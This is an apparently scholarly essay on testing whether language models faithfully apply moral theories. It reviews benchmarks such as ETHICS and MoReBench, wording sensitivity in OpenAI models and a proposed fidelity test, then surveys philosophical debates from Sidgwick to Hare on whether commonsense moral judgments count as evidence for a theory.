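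Going by the first figure, a component that always gave the two philosophers' answer would score about 81% on the utilitarianism part. The one Takeshita and colleagues built scored 81.6%. (With a sample of 100, the true value of that ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.) A component can score above the ceiling only by agreeing with the crowdworkers against the philosophers on some pairs. The philosophers may not be the better judges here, because the label records which of two experiences is more pleasant, and training in ethics gives nobody special authority about that. The disagreement is better evidence that the labels are noisy than that the crowdworkers misunderstood utilitarianism.

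Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every label were correct. ETHICS tests deontology with rules, utilitarianism with pleasantness and virtue ethics with character traits, but each theory can treat all three as morally relevant. The theories differ in which of the three they treat as fundamental and how they derive the others from it.

One of the benchmark's rules is that a teacher should give students feedback. A deontologist accepts it as a duty of the role. A rule utilitarian, who selects rules that maximize well-being, accepts it because students do better under it. A virtue ethicist accepts it because a conscientious teacher gives feedback. Endorsing the rule therefore shows that a model has learned it, but not which of the three theories the model follows. To test for deontology, one would have to find out how the model selects its rules.

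Character traits have the same problem, because a consequentialist can define a virtue as a trait that yields good consequences, and a deontologist can define it as a trait of people who reliably do their duty. Pleasantness is also too widely shared, and it is too narrow because only hedonists think well-being consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain. Many utilitarians are not hedonists.

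Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also ask whether moral theories are the right thing to measure. They find a psychological questionnaire about moral values, which researchers have validated across cultures, more promising. The questionnaire would be suitable for describing a model's moral outlook, but it can't replace a test of whether the model follows its theory, because a respondent's values don't determine what utilitarianism implies.

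### From verdicts to reasons

Asking for reasons distinguishes theories that accept the same rule on different grounds, but researchers have only partly done this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assess verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' judgments. Models had to justify their verdicts in 33 papers, and 27 rated the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether a model's verdict actually rested on the justification it gave.

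Snoswell and colleagues argue that the field should give up reference standards because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They want evaluators to ask instead whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Their argument is strong against a reference standard for moral truth but much weaker against one for fidelity to a theory, because people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree about what it implies in a given case.

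Thirteen of the surveyed papers test steerability, or how well a model adjusts its moral outlook when prompted to. This comes closest to fidelity, since a builder today is more likely to instruct a general model to apply a theory than to train a separate component. In *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short instruction for each theory and scored it on parts of ETHICS.

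| Instruction to GPT-4 | Justice part (%) | Deontology part (%) | Utilitarianism part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 77.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Apply justice | 81.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Apply deontology | 77.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Apply utilitarianism | 75.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |

GPT-4 scored best on each part of the benchmark when given the matching instruction. This is a better sign than a single high score, because the three instructions would have worked about equally well on every part if GPT-4 had ignored their content. But the instructions describe each theory as the benchmark does. The utilitarian instruction is to consider how pleasant the result is for the person in the scenario, which is what the crowdworkers ranked. A utilitarian who cared about everyone affected would have had to disobey this instruction, which GPT-4 followed.

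*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious test that grades the whole analysis. It presents 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good analysis should meet. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. The criteria include identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly from them and avoiding harmful advice. A separate set of 150 examples tests whether models can reason under five named theories, including Kantian deontology and Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism. This set is much closer to a fidelity test than anything in ETHICS, because it names the theory and grades the steps as well as the answer.

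On the general dilemmas, even leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the weighted criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate what the models can do. They first had models write rubrics for dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics' content, while the same models' ordinary responses scored 68% to 72%. The models also listed many relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out.

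Zhu and Lazar then examined the human rubrics. The benchmark's guidelines require each criterion to be general enough that most good responses would meet it. One model, applying this requirement strictly, marked 44% of the 11,450 criteria as failing. After two models rewrote those criteria, the mean score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because more general criteria are usually easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Small models also did nearly as well as the frontier models at writing rubrics. A test on which every model scores about 90 can't show whether small models really are that good at moral analysis. Zhu and Lazar call their claim bounded. They say it concerns structured dilemmas and does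 not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

Their reanalysis covers the general dilemmas, not the named theories. For the named theories, mentioning many considerations would not clearly be a merit, because a theory is partly a view about which considerations count. A response that mentions the promise, the friendship, the consequences and everyone's dignity may score well on a general rubric, but an act utilitarian should set the promise and the friendship aside except where they affect someone's well-being. A rubric for fidelity to a theory would therefore need to deduct marks for giving weight to considerations that don't count under that theory.

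In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning closely without its outputs depending on such considerations, which they call the facsimile problem. They recommend combining tests designed to expose imitation with tests designed to confirm competence.

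The distinction matters when people rely on a model for decisions such as allocating organ transplants, an example given by UAB, the university of one of the co-authors. UAB quotes the team's view that competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. No test can cover every case that a hospital will meet. A model that answers test cases correctly because it tracks the relevant facts should also handle new combinations of those facts, but a model that imitates familiar answers may fail on unfamiliar cases. In Kilov, Hendy and colleagues' *Discerning What Matters* (2025), models did better than people without ethical training on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with many irrelevant ones.

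The same distinction applies to a theory-based component, with the theory deciding which facts are relevant.

### How much depends on the wording

If a verdict rests on the facts that a theory treats as relevant, it should stay the same when the wording changes. Nokhiz and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing small models' answers to different prompts based on the same theory. The prompts evoked the theory through talk of duties, outcomes or virtues without naming it, and each version stressed a different consideration. In one scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking where her dead husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. The objection in one deontological prompt is that the child has broken the duty to tell the truth, while in another it is that telling the woman the truth would breach the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

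The 78% rate of contradiction came from this scenario, where seven pairs of answers out of nine conflicted. By the counts in the study's tables, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontology, 7 of 36 under utilitarianism and 3 of 36 under virtue ethics. (The averages printed for the last two are slightly higher than these counts imply.)

Some of the seven are probably not contradictions. In the pair that Nokhiz and colleagues work through, both answers are hedged. One is that the matter depends on motivations and consequences, and the other is that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. A philosopher who gave both answers would seem vague rather than inconsistent. The researchers count a conflict because the logical translation turns the answers into two conditions for moral correctness that are not equivalent.

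Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found a much clearer effect of wording. He was replicating a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. That study reported that an OpenAI model that reasons before answering was far more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not. It used two standard dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. The study's prompt named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?"

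Himmelreich tried four wordings on four OpenAI models, 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for three of the wordings. The second describes the dilemma in full instead of naming it, and the third asks whether the act is morally permissible. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3 go through a separate reasoning stage before answering.

| Dilemma and wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
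|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Trolley, described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Trolley, "permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Footbridge, original | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Footbridge, described | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
| Footbridge, "permissible" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

GPT-4o had seemed averse to utilitarian answers on the trolley problem because it mostly declined to give a clear answer when a user asked what to do. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice triggered safety refusals, and he argues that a refusal should not count as a moral verdict. Once he changed the question, the difference between the two kinds of model disappeared on the trolley problem, but part of it remained on the footbridge dilemma. There, the reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers when the prompt described the case, though o3's rate fell from 43% to 9% when the question was about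 permissibility.

A "yes" on the trolley problem is poor evidence that a model is utilitarian, since most people also approve of pulling the lever. The footbridge case is more informative because a utilitarian would approve of the push, while most people reject it. Someone who tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem alone would have called it utilitarian. But with the clearer wordings, it approved of pulling the lever almost every time and never approved of the push, as one would expect from a copy of popular opinion.

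Irrelevant factors other than wording also affected the answers. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version and settings. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well be steadier, but a tester can only find out by varying the wording and the date.

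### Building a fidelity test

The labels in a fidelity test should come from the theory. Two philosophers could independently work out what a written statement of the theory implies for each item, before they see any of the model's output. Where they disagree, the tester should clarify the statement or drop the item. This filter is less harmful than the one in ETHICS because it removes items where the theory's implication is unclear and keeps clear implications that most people reject. A separate survey of ordinary people would then show on which of the remaining items most people disagree with the theory's implication.

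Suppose we want to test a component that is meant to follow hedonistic act utilitarianism. We give it the following item.

An elderly neighbour with no family gave you £3,000, and you promised to spend it on a memorial bench after her death. She has now died. Nobody else knows about the money or the promise, and nobody ever will. The bench would give passers-by a little pleasure. The same money would pay for an operation to restore a stranger's sight. You have no other options, and your choice will not affect your habits or anyone else's behaviour. Which should you pay for?

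To derive the label, we can assume that the bench adds 5 units of well-being and the operation adds 60, though any numbers would work as long as the operation clearly adds more. Under the theory, the promise has no weight of its own, and the item rules out any loss of trust, so the operation is the right choice under the theory. Most people would presumably say that you should keep your promise, though a survey would have to confirm this. The word "hedonistic" matters because some utilitarians think that fulfilling a person's wishes benefits her even after her death, and they would have to count that benefit in favor of the bench.

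We then change one fact at a time.

| Version | Change | Theory's verdict | Ordinary opinion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Operation | Bench |
| B | The stranger will have the operation anyway, and your money would only bring it forward by a day, adding 2 units | Bench | Bench |
| C | The woman was your aunt, not your neighbour | Operation | Bench |
| D | She gave you the money as a present, and you promised nothing | Operation | Operation |

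A faithful component should change its verdict in B, where a fact the theory counts has changed enough to reverse the totals. It should not do so in C or D, because neither kinship nor a promise affects the totals here. If it switches to the bench in C, it is giving weight to family ties. If it picks the bench in A and the operation in D, it is giving weight to the promise.

With the 5% error rate used earlier, the complete pattern favours a faithful component over a copy of ordinary opinion by 361 to 1 (19 × 19), because the two should differ on both A and C. But A and C are so alike that a mistake on one would probably recur on the other, in which case the ratio is closer to 19 to 1. Version B is included to catch a cruder shortcut, since a component that had learned always to favour medical treatment would get A, C and D right and fail only on B.

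These versions would do little to test a strict Kantian component, because it should choose the bench in A, B and C, and so should a component that only copied ordinary opinion. Each theory needs its own cases where it disagrees with ordinary opinion, such as the lie to the murderer for strict Kantianism. For virtue ethics, philosophers may not agree on enough verdicts for a test.

A component can't be tested with just one item. It would have to get 59 out of 59 independent items right before we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 5%. Testers should also present each version in several wordings and on several dates, and count refusals separately from verdicts.

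Finally, the tester should ask the component for its reasons and use them to write further versions. Suppose it chooses the operation in A and explains that promises lapse when the person who received them dies. That is the theory's verdict, supported by a reason the theory doesn't give. In a new version, the neighbour is still alive but has moved abroad, and she will believe for the rest of her life that you built the bench. Her experiences are the same whatever you do, so the theory still favours the operation. If the component now switches to the bench, it was probably relying on the reason it gave, and it doesn't follow the theory. If it still chooses the operation, its first verdict probably had some other basis, which the tester still has to find.

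## Philosophical arguments on commonsense judgments as evidence for a theory

Whether agreement with commonsense morality counts in a theory's favour depends on how often commonsense morality is right, and we can't learn that by counting agreements. Utilitarians are especially interested in this question because people often reject their theory for its counterintuitive implications. Sidgwick claimed that utilitarianism largely agrees with commonsense morality, but he did not treat this agreement as proof of the theory.

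### Sidgwick's unconscious utilitarians

In Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from David Hume's observation that a list of every trait useful or pleasant to its possessor or to others would include everything we commonly call a virtue. Sidgwick concludes that commonsense morality is at least "unconsciously Utilitarian", but he recognizes that this establishes little. Honesty, for example, may generally promote happiness even though the honest act does not always produce the most happiness.

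Sidgwick therefore looks for a closer fit between utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Utilitarianism supports the usual exceptions to moral rules as well as the rules themselves, and it ranks duties in roughly the order in which people rank them. When two rules conflict, or when someone asks how far a rule extends, people settle the matter by looking at consequences, even if they insist that the rule is self-evident. He thinks these points are much stronger together than separately.

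The rules also vary with their effects. Sidgwick notes that we expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from most people. He takes other examples from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, who wrote that societies with little commerce condemned lending at interest because the lender usually profited from a neighbour's hardship. This variation is better evidence than a general match, just as a drug's effect is more credible when it varies with the dose.

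One of Sidgwick's examples shows a weakness in the method. He also uses the usefulness of chastity in each sex to explain why people stressed it more in women than in men. Many readers today would call that difference a prejudice. If we can find some usefulness behind a prejudice as easily as behind a sound rule, finding usefulness is not a severe test of the hypothesis.

Sidgwick admits that commonsense morality fits utilitarianism imperfectly. Where the fit fails, he often finds a useful sentiment that people have exaggerated, extended by a bad analogy or kept after it stopped being useful. He also lists deeper causes of error. People have cared about too few beings, misunderstood causes and effects, deferred to rank, accepted false religions and sometimes inherited the peculiar sensitivities of a religious teacher. Competition between societies removed some harmful rules, but a rule can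 help a society survive without making its members happy. The moral codes of other ages have obvious faults, so ours presumably has faults that habit hides. A utilitarian therefore has to revise commonsense morality rather than simply adopt it.

This is also why Sidgwick doesn't want a perfect match. He says proving such a match would be "almost fatal" to utilitarianism's practical claims, because adopting the theory would then make no difference. He compares commonsense morality to a skilled worker's trained instinct, and utilitarianism to the science that later explains the instinct and improves on it.

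The imperfect match between utilitarianism and commonsense morality does not prove utilitarianism. Sidgwick points out that a first principle cannot be derived from other premises, because those premises would then be the real first principles. Utilitarianism also conflicts with ordinary rules at some points, so a proof from those rules would have to reach a conclusion with more authority than its premises. Sidgwick's solution is to grant the rules some validity and then show that they need a more comprehensive principle to complete and control them. This gives a reason to accept utilitarianism to someone who already accepts the rules, but not to an egoist who cares only about his own happiness.

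Sidgwick argued for the truth of utilitarianism from axioms that he thought anyone could grasp by reflection, such as that a rational being should aim at good generally and not just at some part of it. He conceded that this reasoning shows only that the utilitarian principle is one moral axiom, and that further argument is needed to show that it is the sole or supreme one.

Scholars disagree about how far Sidgwick's justification for his theory rests on its agreement with commonsense morality. John Rawls thought this agreement was Sidgwick's whole justification. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, argues that Sidgwick did not treat commonsense morality as evidence at all, and that Book IV addresses only what a particular opponent already believes. Suppose Zelda thinks we should prevent the pain of rational beings. Amy asks why rationality should affect how bad a pain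 is, and Zelda comes to accept that we should prevent all pain. Zelda reached the wider principle through the narrower one, but the wider one justifies the narrower. If she then cited the narrower principle as evidence for the wider, she would be arguing in a circle.

Skelton also reads Sidgwick as holding that you should become less confident if an equally good judge disagrees with you, but that her agreement gives you no further reason for confidence. This can't be quite right. Your present confidence has to equal the average of your possible later levels of confidence, weighted by their probabilities, so if disagreement would lower it, agreement must raise it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose you are 80% confident in a principle and think there is a 90% chance that the other judge will agree. If her disagreement would reduce your confidence to 50%, her agreement should raise it only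 to about 83%. Agreement you strongly expected is therefore weak evidence, which is close to what Sidgwick thought.

### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls gave people's judgments a larger role, but he was selective about whose judgments to use and when. His 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* begins by describing a competent moral judge. Such a person has normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, weighs reasons with an open mind, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls leaves the judge's moral principles out of this description to avoid circularity. He wants to support principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, so he can't define competence as accepting those principles.

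A competent judge's decision counts as a considered judgment only if it meets seven conditions.

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. He does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one.
4. He has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
5. He feels certain of his decision.
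6. Other competent judges, at other times and places, decide similar cases in the same way.
7. He does not reach the decision by consciously applying an ethical theory.

The third condition excludes judgments about imaginary runaway trolleys. The last condition exists because we can't fairly test a principle against judgments people reached by applying it.

The next step is to look for principles that, applied consistently, would give the same verdicts as the judges in each case. This match is one reason to accept the principles. Rawls adds three more tests: competent judges should come to accept the principles after free discussion; the principles should resolve cases that had puzzled the judges, such as disputes about punishment; and they should still seem reasonable when they conflict with some of the judgments.

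This last test allows a theory to overrule a judgment. For example, people often blame someone for a trait he could not have changed even if he had chosen to. When they notice that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such a trait, they may decide that the rule is right and they were wrong to blame him. Rawls would like an explanation of the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but does not require one.

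In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the result of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. In the narrow version, people fit principles to their initial judgments and smooth out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, they consider every plausible set of principles and the arguments for each, and may revise anything, so even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust is only a provisional fixed point. People who use the wide method also reason freely about imaginary cases.

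Norman Daniels developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium in his 1979 article *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*. He argued that we can't justify a moral theory that consists only of judgments and the principles that account for them unless we give the judgments a special status. He added background theories about things like what a person is and what morality does in a society. These theories must get at least some of their support from something other than the judgments that the principles already fit. Suppose someone thinks nobody should be very badly off, and for that reason alone adopts the view that people aren't responsible for their choices. If she then uses this view to support a principle that nobody should be very badly off, she has counted one judgment twice.

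The wide method has no formula for deciding whether to keep a theory or a judgment that conflicts with it. A theory might imply that you owe a starving stranger abroad as much help as you owe a child drowning in front of you, while you judge that you owe the stranger less. You may give up the theory. Or you may look for a relevant difference between the cases, find only that the child is nearer and easier to see, and conclude that your judgment was wrong. The choice depends on how confident you remain in the theory and in the judgment after thinking about both, and on how many of your other beliefs would have to change.

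Agreement between principles and judgments at the end of reflective equilibrium is not evidence for a theory, because the process stops only when they agree. A utilitarian and a Kantian could each bring their own principles and judgments into perfect agreement. Their equilibria would differ in how many firm judgments each had given up and in how well other evidence supported their background theories, and those are the differences worth comparing.

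The political theorist Alice Baderin proposes using the public's judgments about particular cases as the starting point, partly because philosophers' judgments are seldom independent of their principles. Initial agreement between the public's judgments and a philosopher's principles is therefore a fairer test of those principles. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the drawback that only the philosopher makes adjustments, by changing her principles to fit the public's judgments.

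### How a moral seeming could justify a belief

Intuitionists think that moral judgments can have some authority before anyone fits them into a system. In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations on which a natural science depends. A scientist discards some observations as illusions, but only because they conflict with others that are more reliable. Similarly, Ross would give up a conviction only if it conflicted with others that survived reflection better, not merely because it conflicted with a theory.

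Ross thought it self-evident that a promise gives us some reason to keep it, but not that we ought, all things considered, to keep a particular promise. Several duties usually bear on one act, and we have no exact way to weigh them, so our final judgment about the act is only a probable opinion. On his view, then, everyday judgments about particular acts are weaker evidence than the general convictions behind them.

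Michael Huemer gave the modern version of the argument in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He holds that if something seems true to you and you have no reason to doubt it, you have at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers perception and memory as well as ethics. Huemer argues that its critics can't avoid relying on it, since they reject it because some objection seems correct to them. An intuition, in his sense, is how a moral claim seems to you before you reason about it. You can have an intuition and still disbelieve the claim, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

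If Ross or Huemer is right, agreement with commonsense judgments can favour one theory over another. In Ross's example, act utilitarianism implies that we should break a promise to produce one extra unit of good. That seems wrong to us, which would count against the theory. But under Huemer's principle, a seeming gives justification only to the person who has it. If the act also seems wrong to a thousand strangers, their judgments reach us as testimony, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether they judged separately or all absorbed the same view.

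The principle is also very permissive. It may seem obvious to someone brought up to despise a minority that its members deserve less, and Huemer has to allow that this person has some justification for believing it until she learns a reason for doubt. He can reply that such reasons are usually easy to find. In later work he argued that bias has distorted many of our intuitions and recommended relying more on abstract ones. This moves him somewhat from Ross towards Sidgwick and makes the causes of an intuition very important.

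### Coherence among unsupported beliefs

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt objects that reflective equilibrium never explains why the initial judgments deserve any credit. A person's confidence in them doesn't make them credible. Making them consistent doesn't help if none of them had any support to begin with, since a work of fiction can also be consistent.

Brandt is right that coherence can only strengthen support that commonsense judgments already have. Several unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same unlikely story can convince us that it happened, but not if they would have told it either way.

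It is harder to show that moral judgments have no support. Daniels replied that we trust reports of observation partly because scientists have explained how perception works, and that people relied on their eyes long before they had this explanation. We may be at the same early stage in ethics. This seems a fair reason for patience, but people could check what they saw by touching it, and moral judgments have no equally independent check. Defenders also point out that someone who has considered many arguments and removed the contradictions from her views is usually more credible than someone who has not. That is true, but it doesn't show that either person's views are close to the truth.

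The objection also applies beyond Brandt's target. A utilitarian who dismisses judgments about cases still has to trust some other judgment, perhaps Sidgwick's axiom that we should aim at good generally. If a judgment deserves no credit until someone has shown it to be reliable, the axiom deserves none either.

Peter Singer objected in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974) that if a theory is valid when it fits our considered judgments, people in two societies with different judgments could have different valid theories. He also asked why we should not suspect, contrary to Rawls, that our intuitive judgments come from abandoned religions, distorted views of sex and customs that suited circumstances that no longer exist. T. M. Scanlon replies to the first objection that a person can carry out the method of reflective equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting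 the result. When two people's equilibria differ, we can review their choices and ask which of them reasoned better.

Singer's second point is less of a problem for wide reflective equilibrium, which can revise a judgment in light of evidence about its origins. Singer later objected that a method this flexible is close to vacuous. Scanlon largely agrees, but says that the method still rules out privileging or excluding any class of judgments before the process begins. The method is therefore neutral between Sidgwick's trust in axioms and Ross's trust in ordinary convictions, and can't by itself determine how strongly agreement with commonsense morality supports a theory.

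### What the psychology of dilemmas shows

A debunking argument tries to show that a judgment should not count as evidence because its cause is unrelated to its truth. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) based one on research by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene. Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said that it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story excluded both, and kept their verdict without a reason. Singer infers that the intuition produced the verdict and the reasons came later.

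Greene studied why most people approve of diverting the trolley but reject the push in the footbridge dilemma. In brain scans, he and his colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" cases like the footbridge. In a later experiment, a second mental task slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their other answers. Greene proposed that fast emotional reactions produce most characteristically deontological judgments, while slower reasoning produces most utilitarian ones.

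Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could kill at close range for a very long time, but nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until about two centuries ago, so we evolved a strong reaction against pushing someone and none against throwing the switch. Singer concludes that our reluctance to push is no evidence that pushing is wrong, because the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference. He keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he regards as more reasoned.

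Selim Berker replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. The argument needs the premise that our reaction responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness, and no scan can show what is morally relevant. We decide that by thinking about cases and principles, as philosophers always have. Someone who believes that using a person's body as a tool is worse than redirecting a threat will deny that the two cases differ only in closeness.

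Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but he thinks it can be one nearly everybody shares, while the surprising findings come from science. If experiments showed that people's verdicts depended on whether the killer used his hands or a pole, most of them would agree that this shouldn't matter. This seems a good answer for some cases, but it justifies discounting only particular intuitions, one by one, and not every judgment that conflicts with utilitarianism.

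Guy Kahane and colleagues (2012) also questioned the psychology. Greene's dilemmas had mostly paired an intuitive deontological answer with a counterintuitive utilitarian one, so his results could reflect either the kind of answer or how intuitive it was. They added cases where the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one, such as refusing to tell a white lie that would spare someone harm. The differences in brain activity mostly depended on how intuitive an answer was, not on whether it was deontological or utilitarian. If slow thinking is a sign of reliability, it therefore sometimes supports the deontological answer.

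Emotional reactions may also be reliable. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites James Woodward and John Allman for the view that emotional intuitions are harmless short-cuts, which runs contrary to the claim that emotion makes intuitions unreliable. An experienced nurse, for example, may feel that something is wrong with a patient before she can say what. The comparison with moral intuitions works best for situations that people meet often and get feedback on, as they do with most promises but rarely with choices like the footbridge dilemma.

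*Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that a consequentialist who dismisses the intuition that her theory demands too much of us needs an independent reason for doing so. Otherwise, she is simply assuming that her own method is correct. The paper finds such a reason in the neuroscience of intuitions, but it still gives intuitions a modest role and keeps reflective equilibrium.

### Evolution and the charge that debunking spares no theory

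Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes the evolutionary argument much more general. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. For instance, creatures that cared for their young left more descendants than those that did not. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

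Street asks how evolution's influence on our values relates to moral truth, if moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards the truth. If there is one, presumably our ancestors did better because they perceived moral truths. But a simpler biological explanation is that certain attitudes led to behaviour that helped them reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were true. We also can't easily correct the distortion by reflection, because we would have to rely on other values that evolution shaped.

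Street concludes that moral truth depends on our attitudes, and that what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from the values that person already has. This doesn't make our moral judgments worthless. On her view, a theory's fit with your own values matters a great deal, though its fit with most other people's need not matter at all.

Defenders of independent moral truth have replied that a third fact could explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truth. Evolution made us value survival because valuing it helped us survive. If survival is in fact generally good, then our belief that it is good is true, even though we didn't form it by perceiving its truth. Street objects that this reply assumes a moral claim when the reliability of such claims is in question. But we also have to use our eyes to check whether eyesight is reliable, so some circularity may be unavoidable.

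Singer wants an argument that debunks common intuitions without also debunking utilitarianism. In his 2005 article, he notes that genes that make us favour our children over strangers tend to spread, but he sees no evolutionary advantage in caring about others merely because they are human. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution therefore explains away our partiality towards ourselves and our families, but not the principle of universal benevolence, which we must have reached by reason.

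Kahane (2014) replied that this argument defeats itself. Utilitarians also need the belief that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief very well, since animals that disliked injury lived longer. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, utilitarians lose the belief about suffering, and without it universal benevolence doesn't specify what to promote. If we can defend the belief about suffering despite its origin, we may be able to defend partiality in the same way. He advised utilitarians not to use such arguments.

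Cultural explanations can also apply to the judgments behind competing theories. Singer suspects that some common views about killing are left over from Christianity, but the idea that every stranger's good matters as much as one's own may be too. A debunking argument helps one theory against another only if it identifies an influence that distorts the judgments behind one but not those behind the other. Self-interest, false factual beliefs and the order in which questions are asked are all influences of this kind, and each can affect utilitarians too.

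### Past moral error

Slavery was widely accepted for most of recorded history. Aristotle, whose account of the virtues philosophers still use, argued that some people were slaves by nature. A theory that matched the moral opinion of many past societies would have permitted slavery, which raises the question of why matching present opinion should count in a theory's favor.

Rawls's conditions for considered judgments partly answer the objection that slavery was once widely accepted. Slaveholders gained from their verdict and rarely imagined the interests of enslaved people as their own. Nobody gave the enslaved a fair chance to state their side. The slaveholders' acceptance of slavery therefore wasn't a considered judgment, and the consensus is much weaker evidence because it left out the enslaved. But many people who owned no slaves also accepted slavery and would have thought themselves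 impartial. We can more easily see that a judgment fails the conditions after we have rejected it.

The argument from past error also depends on a moral judgment. We know the old consensus on slavery was mistaken because we are confident that slavery is wrong, so the argument can't show that firm moral judgments are worthless as evidence without undermining its own premise. It does show that a confident majority can be badly wrong, which is how Sidgwick used it.

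A fairly reliable morality could be right about nearly every everyday case and still permit something terrible. Evan Williams argued in 2015 that our society is probably guilty of some large wrong that it hasn't noticed, partly because there are so many ways to go wrong. If we faced ten separate questions of that importance and had a 95% chance of being right about each, our chance of being right about all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

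Many past moral errors concerned people whom the majority didn't count as fully its own, including slaves, foreigners, women and religious minorities, as we would expect from Sidgwick's point about limited sympathy. Agreement about how to treat a friend or neighbour is therefore better evidence than agreement about how to treat those with little say in forming the consensus, such as animals and future generations.

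Some utilitarians claim that their theory has a better record than its rivals of anticipating later moral views. Jeremy Bentham defended the interests of animals and, in writings he left unpublished, argued against punishing homosexual acts. Such cases support utilitarianism, because its conclusions were right when most people rejected them. But the record is mixed. John Stuart Mill argued for women's equality but also thought despotism a legitimate way to govern people he called barbarians. Other principles have also led people to views ahead of their time. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, appealed to the golden rule when they petitioned against slavery in 1688.

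### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare thought a utilitarian should expect to share most people's moral intuitions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished intuitive thinking, in which we follow simple principles ingrained by our upbringing, from critical thinking, in which we work out what would be best for everyone affected. An archangel with complete information and no bias would need only critical thinking. Humans have limited time and knowledge and easily deceive themselves, so they usually do better by following sound principles. They use critical thinking to choose these principles and to settle conflicts between them.

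Suppose you are tempted to break 100 promises. Breaking 5 of them would do 10 units of good each on balance, and breaking the other 95 would do 10 units of harm each. If you always keep your word, you miss 50 units of good. If you judge each case separately, you may spot all 5 but also talk yourself into breaking 15 promises you should have kept, so you gain 50 units and lose 150. By utilitarian standards, then, you should become someone who keeps promises and who feels bad about breaking one even when it is right to do so.

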